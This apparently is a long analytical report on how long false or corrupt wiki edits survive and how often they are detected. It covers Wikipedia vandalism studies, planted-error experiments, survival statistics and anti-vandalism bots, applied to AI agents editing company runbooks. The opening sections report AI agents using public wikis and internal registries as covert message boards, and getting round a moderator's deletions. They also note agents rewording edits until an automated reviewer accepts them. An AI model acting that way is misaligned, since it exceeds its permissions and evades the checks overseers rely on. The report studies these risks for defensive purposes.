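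Von Arx said in a Reuters story carried by Euronext that her group had found credible signs of agent activity on 23 more sites besides DseWiki, and that nobody knew how much was still undiscovered. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period the group had first described.

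Agents have also repurposed shared spaces inside organizations. Lütje cites reports that OpenAI agents used an internal package registry, a store of reusable software, as a message board, and that agents at the UK AI Security Institute left each other instructions in a code repository. Agents could use a company wiki the same way, and may already have permission to write to it.

### Wikimedia's investigation

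Reports like these led the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to search its own systems. It published the results on October 5, 2026, in a statement by its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), the foundation found test edits in sandboxes, which are practice areas, and changes to a citation tool's configuration. It also found failed attempts to compromise a note-taking service and millions of automated requests for data. The requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

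Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes passages from a Wikimedia Foundation statement, which say that almost all the agents' edits were sandbox tests and that none appeared on pages general readers would see. Wikipedia allows bots that its community has approved, but nobody sought approval for these. The foundation found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had compromised its data.

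The foundation says only that it believes OpenAI operated the agents. Deckelmann expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Although Wikipedia has two decades of experience with unwanted edits and a professional security team, it investigated only after reading about agents on other sites. It also lacked records of what each agent did and on whose instructions, which a company should have for its own agents. Attribution should therefore be easier inside a company, unless agents edit through their users' accounts, in which case the page history will show an employee's name.

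The few changes to the citation tool were the closest either incident came to subtle editing. They affected a setting that most readers never see, and the foundation considered them potentially malicious. But it thinks they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other services. The agents don't appear to have been trying to add false information to an article.

### Why these edits say little about subtle corruption

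The DseWiki edits were very conspicuous. Agents suddenly made nearly 2,000 changes a day on a wiki that had been almost inactive, many of them to pages with names no human author would choose. Anyone who opened the recent-changes list would have seen that something was wrong, and software could have detected the problem just by counting edits.

The agents had no reason to hide their messages from the wiki's readers. They wrote for other agents, and obvious, repeated page names helped those agents find the messages quickly. By contrast, someone who wants operators to switch a database too early needs only one edit, which works best if it resembles the edits around it.

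The nine days before the first cleanup therefore show how long spam lasted on a neglected wiki. A single altered number would presumably have lasted longer there, but nothing in the incident indicates how much longer. The incident also doesn't help estimate a detection rate, because the investigators found these edits by asking a language model which kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and then checking such sites. That method can find a wiki full of agents' messages, but it would probably miss one changed line from a trusted account.

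The backup copies are more informative because they show agents adapting to a check with no evident wish to mislead the wiki's readers. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and within days they had recognized how a moderator was deleting pages and found a way around it. An agent may adapt to a check simply because the check gets in the way of its work, for instance by rewording an edit until an automated reviewer accepts it.

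### Deliberate corruption of an internal wiki

A documented case would need evidence of an internal wiki in real use, a false or misleading edit that looked ordinary, and intent to deceive. The 2026 incidents don't meet that standard. DseWiki and Wikimedia's wikis are public, and the edits there were mostly messages and tests. The Amazon outage involved an internal wiki, but the company says the page was just outdated. The benchmarks measure what agents do only in simulations.

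The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that AI agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which volunteers and security staff would then have to find and undo (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation did not report finding any such edits.

The lack of a case among these incidents is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Outsiders could investigate DseWiki because its history was public. A company whose runbook was tampered with could choose not to disclose it, or might mistake the tampering for an honest error.

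The experiments show that someone could use agents to corrupt a company's documents. Agents make plausible errors without any encouragement, and in CAVE-Bench a false complaint often led them to change correct work. The experiments don't show how often anyone has tried this against a real company, so an organization can't estimate its risk from a historical rate of attacks. It can still plant such edits itself and measure whether its checks catch them.

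## How long bad edits last before someone finds them

Wikipedia's editors undo most obvious vandalism within minutes, but some false statements last for years. The usual measure, time to revert, can mislead because a few long-lived errors can pull the mean far above the median, and because it leaves out errors nobody has found.

### Means and medians

Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, picked 100 random articles from the English Wikipedia and searched each one's history backward from the latest change for a clear case of vandalism. Seventy-five articles had none. In 23 of the other 25, editors had corrected the most recent case, and the median time to correction was four minutes.

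The mean of the same 23 times is about 5.2 days. One case lasted 106 days, nearly 90% of the total, and without it the mean drops to about 14 hours. Cobb argues that the times follow a distribution with such a long tail that it has no finite mean, so the sample mean would not stabilize even with many more cases. Twenty-three cases are too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, researchers at MIT and IBM, had found the same gap in 2004 in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*. They used Wikipedia's history up to May 2003 to study mass deletions, which they defined as edits that left a page at least 90% smaller than its previous maximum size.

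| Sample | Cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Mass deletions that left an obscenity on the page | 47 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 days |
| Vandalism in Cobb's sample that editors corrected | 23 | 4 minutes | 5.2 days |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest and mostly describe obvious damage. Cobb thought that about 8% of the vandalism came from people who wanted to make lasting changes that were hard to notice, such as misspelling an obscure name or giving a plausible but wrong location. One subtle change from February 2007 was still on its page when Cobb found it more than two years later.

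### Errors that nobody has found

Cobb's median correction time leaves out the two cases that editors never corrected. Counting those two as the longest-lasting cases raises the median only from four minutes to five. But the sample includes uncorrected vandalism only if Cobb recognized it, and Cobb could have missed a false date that Wikipedia's editors also missed.

Leaving out uncorrected cases can make a much bigger difference. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Each rule raises an alert when activity on a computer matches a pattern, and maintainers add exclusions to stop false alarms. An earlier study looked at rule changes that maintainers later reversed, and found that the median time to reversal was 114.5 hours, or just under five days. Dhananjeyan and U followed all the exclusions, including those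 that nobody removed, and estimated that 86.7% were still in force after three years.

Many of those exclusions are probably sound, so 86.7% is not an error rate. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the five-day figure that maintainers soon revisit their changes. In one respect, these rules are more like a company's runbooks than Wikipedia is, because people have a reason to add an exclusion when false alarms start, but nobody is responsible for removing it later.

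Analysts sometimes exclude slow reverts deliberately. One of the Wikimedia Foundation's daily data feeds marks an edit as reverted only if editors revert it within 48 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, an engineering task about removing this limit, notes that between 10% and 50% of reverts happen later than that, depending on the wiki. A plan to evaluate Automoderator, software that reverts suspicious edits, counts an edit as vandalism only if another editor reverts it within 12 hours, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis*. The median time to revert therefore cannot exceed 12 hours, even if the worst damage lasts much longer.

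A quick revert doesn't always mean that someone else found a bad edit. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) looked at 16,381 edits by newcomers that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted. Of these, 12,666 were reverted within 48 hours, but in 1,375 of those cases the newcomers were undoing their own edits, mostly to fix small mistakes or after testing how editing works.

Survival analysis offers a better way to handle uncorrected errors, because each one counts for as long as researchers have observed it. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share of errors that last beyond time *t* as

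*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*),

where the product covers every time *tᵢ* up to *t* at which somebody corrected an error, *dᵢ* is the number corrected at that time, and *nᵢ* is the number still uncorrected and under observation just before it.

Suppose an audit of a company wiki finds ten errors. Staff had already corrected five of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 30 days. The other five are still there and are 10, 20, 100, 200 and 300 days old. The median time to revert for the corrected errors is 2 days. The Kaplan–Meier calculation also includes the uncorrected errors. In it, 80% of the errors last beyond day 1, 70% beyond day 2 and 60% beyond day 3. Two of the six remaining errors are dropped before day 30 because they are not yet that old, and nobody knows whether they will last that long. Staff corrected one of the other four on day 30, which lowers the share from 60% to 45%. The estimated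 median is therefore 30 days, 15 times the median for the corrected errors alone.

This method works only if someone knows about the uncorrected errors. An organization can find them through an audit, take them from an outside list of known errors, or plant them itself.

### How discovery slows down

Kumar and colleagues measured how long 21,218 hoax articles lasted on Wikipedia, from when a patroller first checked the new article to when an editor flagged it as a hoax. The study covers only hoaxes that editors eventually found, so the figures leave out any that are still undiscovered.

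Patrollers work fast. They checked 80% of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month, and about 1% lasted more than a year. For 1,000 hoaxes, that gives:

| Period after the patroller's check | Hoaxes found | Hoaxes left |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 900 | 100 |
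| Rest of the first day | 20 | 80 |
| Rest of the first week | 20 | 60 |
| Rest of the first month | 20 | 40 |
| Rest of the first year | about 30 | about 10 |

Editors found 900 hoaxes in the first hour, 20 more in the next 23 hours, another 20 in the six days after that, and 20 more in about the next three weeks.

The longer a hoax lasts, the more likely it is to keep surviving. Only 80 of the 1,000 outlast the first day, but about 40 of those last at least another month. Kumar and colleagues put the chance of one of these 80 lasting at least another year at 18%, which would be about 14 hoaxes. The table has only about 10 left after a year because its figures are rounded, and a true share of 1.4% would round to 1%.

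The slowdown has two plausible causes. Editors may find the clumsy hoaxes first, leaving the convincing ones. Older articles also get less attention, because patrollers watch a list of new articles. The survival figures can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Showing old pages to reviewers again would help if the problem is attention, but if the remaining hoaxes are convincing, reviewers would also need better evidence.

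Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* describes how attention to an edit declines over time. Filters block some edits before publication, and bots revert others within seconds. People watching recent changes catch more within seconds or minutes. After that, editors mostly find bad edits while reading or while investigating someone's other edits, which may take days or, more rarely, years. According to the task's description, a page's history doesn't usually show how an editor found a bad edit, so a revert after two minutes may have been luck.

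Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, could not get the patrol records used in the hoax study because they are not public, so they used a list of 190 known hoaxes instead. To qualify for that list, a hoax must have escaped detection for more than a month or attracted reliable media coverage. The list is therefore useful for studying successful hoaxes, but it can't show how long a typical hoax lasts.

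The record for the longest-lived hoax is also weak evidence of how long hoaxes can last, because it covers only hoaxes that editors have found. In August 2020, editors discovered that *Mustelodon*, supposedly an extinct mammal, had never existed. The Signpost (2020) reported that the hoax had lasted 14 years and 9 months, the longest of any documented on Wikipedia, beating a record set by another hoax discovered that same month. In February 2026, an editor exposed the biography of an invented composer, Jacob Isaacson, after 17 years and 238 days. *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026), the editor's account, says such an article would not survive an hour today. That may be true of a new article without sources, but Isaacson's biography appeared in June 2008, seven months after Wikipedia began patrolling new pages.

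### Citations to retracted papers

A careful reader might suspect an invented composer with no sources, but some errors can't be detected without knowing a particular fact from elsewhere. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied one such kind of error, citations to scientific papers that journals later retracted. They used a public database of retractions, so they could identify bad citations that no Wikipedia editor had noticed.

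Of the 845 citations that needed correcting, editors had dealt with 83 before the retraction, which left 762 for the survival analysis. Time to correction was measured from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page until an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the text. The median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. By October 2024, editors still had not corrected 278 of the citations.

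The median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The slow correction in the health sciences is surprising because Wikipedia has an active group of specialist medical editors. Shi and colleagues suggest that tracking retractions by hand may be more work than volunteers can do.

Citations to retracted papers were not corrected significantly faster on pages with more editors. A large group of editors may be good at spotting a blanked page, but an editor would need to know about the retraction to spot this kind of error. Citations lasted longer when other scientists had cited the paper often, perhaps because editors hesitated to challenge a well-known source.

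Direct warnings seem to speed up corrections. After RetractionBot, which checks citations against the retraction database, added a notice to a page's reference list, editors corrected the citation at 2.34 times the rate otherwise expected. Software also helps with ordinary vandalism, which took nearly twice as long to revert when one anti-vandalism bot temporarily failed.

The 3.68 years is not an estimate of how long a subtle corrupt edit lasts. Shi and colleagues did not count a notice in the reference list as a correction, which lengthens the times, and a statement can be true even if its source has been retracted. Of the 845 citations, 608 were already on Wikipedia when the papers they cite were retracted. Those pages became outdated without an edit, so patrollers had no diff to check. Editors added the other 237 after the retraction, without a warning. These are closer to subtle corruption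 because each citation was already wrong when it was added and looked like any other well-sourced addition.

In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, a researcher who was not involved in the study, says that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right" and notes that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers it cites. Shi replies that retractions are rare in science generally. He is right that the low share proves little, because it doesn't measure how many of the bad citations editors catch. "Eventually" is also generous, because about a third of the citations were still uncorrected when the study ended.

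### Time multiplied by readers

An error does no harm while nobody reads it. A rough estimate of the harm it causes is

harm = days uncorrected × readings per day × share of readers who act on it × cost each time.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured the first two factors together by estimating how often people viewed damaged versions of articles. They identified damage from reverts whose edit summaries suggested vandalism repair or the use of an anti-vandalism tool or bot. Between September 2002 and October 2006, the English Wikipedia had about 51 billion views, of which 188 million (0.37%) were of damaged pages. In the final month the share was 0.67%.

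Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within an estimated one view, so these did essentially no harm. About 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 0.75% for more than 1,000. These figures exclude damage that nobody repaired.

In the most-viewed incident, someone deleted all the text in an article called "Message". The page stayed empty for 35 hours, during which people viewed it about 120,000 times. The article came first in Google's results for that word, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it, so an organization shouldn't assume that its most-viewed pages are the best checked.

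Isaacson's biography got less than one human view a day, or fewer than 6,500 over more than 17 years. "Message" got about 20 times as many in a day and a half. The biography is by far the worse failure if judged by time alone. Views aren't enough to determine which did more harm, because a blank page doesn't mislead the people who see it.

The type of damage affects the last two factors in the formula. Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges classify 308 incidents, and at least two judges saw misinformation in 20% of them. In another 64, only one judge saw it. In one subtle case, an editor changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both are correct translations, but only "inside" fits the social custom the article describes. Readers who don't know Japanese well would have no reason to object.

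A hoax that gets few views a day can still accumulate many if it lasts. Kumar and colleagues counted views for the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week. The median hoax got three views a day, and 86% got fewer than ten. Hoaxes that lasted longer tended to get slightly fewer views per day but more in total. More than 1,000 views went to each of 375 hoaxes, including 24 that got more than 10,000. Articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had far more views, over 250 million by October 2024, although many readers would never have reached the citation.

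### A page that few people read

A rarely used runbook may seem to carry little risk, because few people will read an error in it. Few people will notice the error either. Suppose that nobody patrols the wiki and that each reader independently has a chance *q* of noticing and fixing the error. On average, it then takes 1/*q* readings to find it, however popular the page is. If the page gets *r* readings a year, the expected time to discovery is

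1/(*q* × *r*) years.

In the runbook example, an agent changed the wait before a database switch from 15 minutes to 5. If one operator in ten would notice the error, it takes ten readings on average to find it, and the nine operators before that may switch the database too early. Ten readings take six hours on a page read 40 times a day and two and a half years on a page read four times a year, but the expected number of misled operators is the same.

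One in ten is only an illustration, and the true figure may be lower. Even when people knew that one of two articles was a hoax, they identified the hoax only 66% of the time, and an operator in the middle of an outage isn't looking for errors. The chance of noticing also varies between errors. Kumar and colleagues found that long-lived hoaxes collected more views in total than short-lived ones, which would not have happened if every hoax were equally noticeable. An edit that looks ordinary has a smaller *q*, so it misleads more people before someone finds it.

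A year without a challenge is also a weak reason to trust a line. Suppose 1% of a wiki's edits are corrupt and people discover them as quickly as Wikipedia's editors discovered hoaxes. Of the corrupt edits, 8% outlast the first day, so an edit still there a day later has about a 0.08% chance of being corrupt. Another month without a challenge lowers that only to about 0.04%, because most of the checking happened on the first day.

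If nobody has opened the page since the edit, the chance that the edit is bad is still 1%, whether it was made a day ago or five years ago. The number of times people have read the page since the edit is therefore a better guide than the edit's age. Even that number is little help if the readers had no way of knowing how long the wait should be.

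## What share of planted errors gets caught

Revert logs leave out the bad edits that nobody found, and there may be few of these or many. Suppose a company's staff reverted ten corrupt edits last year. If their checks catch half of all corrupt edits, another ten are still on the wiki. If the checks catch only a tenth, another 90 are. In general,

missed edits = found edits × (1 − *d*) / *d*,

where *d* is the detection rate. To measure *d*, somebody can plant errors, which means inserting known false statements on purpose and counting how many survive. Several people have done this on Wikipedia, and their results range from every error caught to almost none.

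### The experiments

In 2004 the academic Alexander Halavais made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia articles, and editors removed all of them within three hours. The changes ranged from obvious to subtle, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers*. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) gives two of the subtle ones: that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. CommerceNet's *Decentralized Authoring Can Be Self-Healing* (2004) quotes Halavais's announcement of the test, in which he said he planned to wait about two weeks and expected most of the errors to survive.

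The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested what happens to isolated falsehoods by adding small false claims, or "fibs", to Wikipedia articles about philosophers in November and December 2007. He removed any that remained after 48 hours. He reported the results in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) and published the raw data as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*. The data list 36 fibs in 35 articles. Editors reverted 15, flagged three and left 18 alone.

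*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results". In the meantime, Wikipedia had gained better tools, including the ORES scoring service. Magnus's blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023) mentions a colleague's view that Wikipedia had also changed its culture and practices to address at least some of the early worries. Those changes don't seem to have made much difference to this kind of error, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement.

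Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor and a critic of the site, waited much longer. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes his report that he put misinformation into 30 articles and that in 63% of cases, which would be 19, it lasted for weeks or months. One planted error was the claim that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock. A Washington Post story carried by IOL gives 31 articles, with half the errors still undiscovered after more than two months. Both accounts could be roughly right if editors found a few of the longer-lasting errors before the experiment ended, but that doesn't explain why the number of articles differs.

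The writer Gwern Branwen tested deletions. In a message to a Wikipedia mailing list, Branwen (2012) described how an editor without an account removed 100 random external links. Branwen's *In defense of inclusionism* (2009), an essay later updated with the result, reports that about 96% of the removals went unnoticed. This is the only one of these experiments that resembles the deleted exception in the runbook, although a missing link isn't a false statement.

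### One discovery that exposes the rest

Halavais made all his changes from one account. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, explains that a user noticed the account's bad changes and undid them all. Magnus calls this an association effect, in which an editor finds one error and then finds the others by checking what else the same person changed.

When one account makes many errors, an editor who notices one can find the others by checking the rest of the account's edits. Halavais planted 13 errors. If each, on its own, had only a one-in-ten chance of being noticed within three hours, the chance that somebody would notice at least one was 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. His result is therefore compatible with editors noticing nearly every error or missing most of them, since they may have made only one independent discovery. His public announcement might also have put some editors on alert.

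Magnus tried to make it hard to trace one fib to another, but editors still managed to. One user reverted fibs about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them, each after about 45 minutes. Another user removed three more in a row after about five hours. When an editor deleted a fib about John Stuart Mill, Magnus waited an hour and a half and added a different one to the same article. The same editor removed that one too and sent a final warning.

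After adjusting for association and other factors, Magnus counts 10 of 28 fibs (36%) as corrected or flagged within 48 hours. The other 18 survived, the same number as in the raw data, so the adjustment removed only eight fibs that had been caught. The adjustment explains why Anderson, in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, puts the result at between a third and a half.

Catching one error doesn't always lead editors to others by the same person. Editors noticed a few of Branwen's 100 link removals, but this evidently didn't lead them to the rest. Removing a link is ordinary maintenance, so somebody who restores one has little reason to investigate the person who removed it. An editor is more likely to look further when the first error seems malicious or absurd.

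This limits how much association can help a company. Its agent may make hundreds of good edits for each bad one, so a reviewer who finds a wrong number will probably correct it and assume it was an honest mistake. Association also can't help when an outsider gets only one false line into a runbook, because there are no other edits to find.

Judging edits by who made them can even restore errors. Kohs had repaired eight of the 30 articles in his experiment when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, on the grounds that a blocked editor's edits must be reverted on sight. A company that reverted all of a faulty agent's edits could also restore errors, because some of those edits may have been corrections.

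### Waiting time and prominence

Halavais's errors had the lowest survival rate even though editors had only three hours to find them, so waiting time doesn't explain the different results.

Editors catch more errors when they have more time, but slowly. In Magnus's first study, they caught 18 fibs within the 48-hour deadline, 16 of them in the first nine hours. They caught a nineteenth, about David Hume, just after the deadline. Almost 52 hours after Magnus added it, a vandal put sexually explicit nonsense into the article, and the editor who removed the nonsense flagged the fib two minutes later. Without the vandalism, the fib might have lasted much longer.

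Kohs's errors were up for weeks, yet editors seem to have caught only about 37% of them early on, close to Magnus's adjusted figure of 36% after two days. The match is partly luck, since the two men planted different claims in different articles, but it fits the slowdown in the discovery of hoax articles. Magnus also quotes Dan Tynan, who added a made-up fact to a technology executive's biography. It lasted three months and nearly 200 edits, so people who edit a page evidently don't check the rest of it.

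The evidence on prominence is mixed. Anderson reports that corrections took about twice as long in Magnus's less prominent articles. But the fibs that survived 48 hours included those about Bertrand Russell, René Descartes, Friedrich Nietzsche and Immanuel Kant, some of the best-known philosophers in the sample. In Kohs's test, editors corrected an error about an obscure canal in New York but missed the ones in "Inflammation" and "Mediterranean climate". The Washington Post story notes that false claims about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history also survived, and links this to most editors being young, white, Western men. That explanation rests on a handful of articles, but it is more convincing than one based on fame alone. A page is safer if someone who knows the subject watches it, regardless of how many other people read it.

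In the comments on TParis's *What made Wikipedia lose its reputation?* (2015), one editor thought that the number of articles didn't matter much, because patrollers only have to keep up with new edits. Another, who had brought up Kohs's test, replied that patrolling had never come close to a rigorous check of sources, and that hundreds of thousands of articles were on no active editor's watchlist. The experiments support the second editor, since half of Magnus's fibs got past the patrollers.

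### How checkable the claims were

One might expect editors to catch the claims that are easiest to check. These fibs from Magnus's first study show no such pattern:

| False claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Michel Foucault painted his mother and the Eiffel Tower in art therapy | Reverted after 3 minutes |
| Aristotle wrote a lost work on the ethics of animal care | Flagged after 1.5 hours |
| Colleagues called Martin Heidegger "Edmund II" | Reverted after 5.5 hours |
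| G. W. F. Hegel, drunk, ran naked through a foyer chanting a prayer | Reverted after 7.75 hours |
| Boethius lost two fingers in a childhood accident | Reverted after 21 hours |
| Salomon Maimon died of a wound from a duel | Not fixed |
| Arthur Prior wrote a book draft that has since disappeared | Not fixed |
| J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose | Not fixed |

A planted error that is easy to check can survive if nobody thinks to check it. The claim that Maimon died in a duel survived, though a biography would have settled how he died. The rhyolite error in Kohs's test lasted more than six weeks, though any dictionary would have contradicted it. Editors also treated two hard-to-disprove claims differently, flagging the one about Aristotle's lost manuscript and leaving the one about Prior's alone.

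Some of the catches may not have involved checking the facts either. The editor who removed Heidegger's nickname called it "undue weight to trivial assertion", an objection to its importance rather than its truth. The user who reverted the Foucault fib sent a scripted warning about adding content without a reliable source. Magnus's fibs were all new sentences, and editors could object to them without knowing they were false. An agent that changes a 15 to a 5 in a runbook adds no trivia and leaves the existing source in place, so neither objection would apply.

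Magnus could have included a control group by also adding true but equally trivial sentences without sources, then comparing how often editors removed the true and false ones. If they had removed 30% of the true sentences, a 36% catch rate would mostly reflect a dislike of unsourced additions by strangers rather than an ability to recognize errors. The published results don't include a false positive rate, although people do revert good edits, as the editor who undid Kohs's repairs did.

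### Planting falsehoods in public

Wikipedia's readers haven't agreed to take part in these experiments, and its volunteers have to clean up afterward. CommerceNet called Halavais's test a "terrible idea" while admiring the result. In a letter in Silicon Valley Watcher's *A Reader Writes*, a reader complained that Halavais had hidden behind a pseudonym and, when confronted, explained away vandalism as research. The reader was especially troubled because Halavais had become vice president of an association that presents itself as an authority on the ethics of internet research. Halavais's announcement partly answers the complaint, since it described the test and promised to repair any damage. But he made the changes before announcing them, and a public announcement doesn't establish Wikipedia's consent.

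Magnus took more precautions than Kohs. He chose dead philosophers and mostly harmless details, and deleted surviving fibs after two days. Kohs left his errors up for much longer, and his attempt to repair them went badly wrong. He estimated that three of the affected pages alone had more than 125,000 views, though many of those readers may never have reached the false sentence.

Even a prompt repair can come too late, because people may already have copied the error from Wikipedia. Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) describes an invented term that some editors were sure they had heard before. When they looked for evidence, every use they found traced back to Wikipedia. A prankster invented an Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, for Wikipedia, and the name ended up in books.

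Researchers can track existing errors instead of planting new ones, as Shi and colleagues did with citations to retracted papers, but this requires an outside list that identifies the errors. Planting works for any kind of claim, but the safeguards restrict what it can measure. Nobody can responsibly put a wrong drug dose into a public encyclopedia to see how long it lasts, so the published experiments mostly concern errors that do little harm.

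An internal test avoids part of the objection because a company can authorize the test, tell its staff that tests take place, and keep outsiders from reading the affected pages. The company still has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted error and that no agent copies it into another page before the company removes it.

### Why there is no general detection rate

The results differ too much to average. Halavais's 100% mostly reflects one person's decision to check an account. Magnus's 36% applies to biographies of philosophers, and he sees no reason to expect the same rate on other topics. Branwen's 4% concerns missing links, many of which readers did not need.

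Magnus's study had 10 catches among 28 fibs, so chance alone leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 21% to 54%. In the example of the ten corrupt edits that staff found last year, they would have missed about nine others at a catch rate of 54% and about 38 at 21%. Applying this interval to the company also assumes that its pages, readers and errors are like Magnus's, but they are different.

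The experiments show that plausible falsehoods often get past a large and active community. Half of Magnus's fibs survived for two days, and most of Kohs's errors lasted for weeks. A company wiki has fewer readers, so its detection rate could well be lower. But the engineer responsible for a database might spot a wrong waiting time immediately, which no volunteer could do for Maimon's duel. Only a test on the company's own pages can show whether the smaller readership or the engineers' knowledge matters more.

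## How software scores edits, and what its scores mean

Magnus's results barely changed after Wikipedia gained better software for scoring how suspicious edits look. Such software removes a lot of obvious vandalism within seconds, but it is much less useful against a wrong number added by a trusted account, largely because of the information its models use and how researchers train and test them.

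### From an edit to a decision

In July 2022, someone without an account added the words "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to Wikipedia's article on the balaclava and described the change as "grammar". *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) uses this edit to explain how its scoring model works.

The software first converts an edit into features, which are measurements a model can use. Some describe the text, in this case nine words and three punctuation marks inserted and nothing removed. Others describe the page, such as its title and language, or the editor, who in this case had no account. The model combines the features into a score between 0 and 1, using patterns from millions of earlier edits that editors either reverted or left alone.

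The software then compares the score with a threshold, a cutoff that people have chosen. It may revert every edit above the threshold or put those edits in a queue for patrollers. A lower threshold catches more bad edits but also flags more good ones. Automatic reverts need a higher threshold than a queue does because nobody looks at the edit before the software undoes it.

### Word lists, ClueBot NG and editor behavior

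Early anti-vandalism bots used lists of banned words and simple rules, and reverted an edit if it matched enough of them. They caught only about 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the page of the bot that replaced them on the English edition. They also reverted many good edits, because most of the rules had innocent exceptions, such as a swear word that belongs in an article about a song.

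ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have labeled as vandalism or constructive. It compares how often the two kinds of edit added each word and each two-word phrase. An ordinary word can therefore count as evidence against vandalism, just as an insult can count as evidence for it. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce the score.

People choose the highest false positive rate they will accept from ClueBot NG, and the software finds the matching threshold using labeled edits that were not part of its training. The bot caught about 40% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 55% at an earlier setting of 0.25%. The page still gave these figures in June 2024 but doesn't date the tests behind them, so they may not reflect the bot's current performance.

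Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, close to the share that Wikipedia's editors revert. At the 0.1% setting, the bot would catch 1,600 of them and wrongly revert 96 good edits. At 0.25%, it would catch 2,200 and wrongly revert 240. The operators gave up the extra 600 catches to avoid 144 wrong reverts. According to the page, the bot can classify over 90% of edits correctly, but in this example a program that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.

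ClueBot NG also has filters that override the score. It doesn't revert users on a whitelist, or users with many edits and few warnings. These filters prevent a fair number of mistakes and, according to the page, rarely let vandalism through.

Other tools relied more on information about the editor than on the text. STiki scored edits mainly by their metadata, such as the time, the article and the edit summary, and by a reputation score based on how often others had reverted the editor. A trusted user then decided whether to revert the edit.

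In *VEWS*, Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) describe an early warning system that ignores the text of edits and judges accounts by their behavior. They compared 17,027 accounts that administrators had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 others. In their first four edits, ordinary users edited discussion pages 62% of the time, compared with 11.1% for vandals. Vandals also moved on to new pages faster. The system classified about 88% of the accounts correctly, compared with 77.4% when using only whether an account's first edit was on a discussion page. Treating every account that ClueBot NG had reverted as a vandal gave 71.4%, though ClueBot NG was built to judge edits rather than accounts.

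About half the accounts in this sample belonged to vandals, a far higher share than would be normal on a live wiki, and the results are more than ten years old. They still show that a program could learn a lot about Wikipedia's vandals without reading the text they wrote.

### Four outages in 2011

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for several days to several weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the outages as natural experiments to see what the bot contributed. The overall time to revert edits almost doubled while it was down. At first, editors reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

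The bot therefore helped mainly by removing damage sooner. Without the bot, people could still find most of what it caught, but readers saw the damage for longer. This result depended on having people who were already watching for vandalism and could take over the bot's work. In a company where nobody patrols the wiki, the same edits might stay up indefinitely.

The outages provide little evidence about subtle corruption, because Geiger and Halfaker measured edits that somebody reverted. An error that both the bot and the editors missed would not have affected the results. However, if the bot had been catching many errors that people could not recognize, those errors should have stayed on the pages after the outages. Editors caught up, which suggests that they and the bot mostly detected the same kinds of edit.

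### Today's revert-risk models

A revert-risk model estimates the probability that editors will revert an edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues built one that covers 47 languages. A language model processes the page's title and the inserted, changed and deleted passages. A second model then combines the language model's outputs with details of the edit and the editor. They trained the system on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on edits from the following week.

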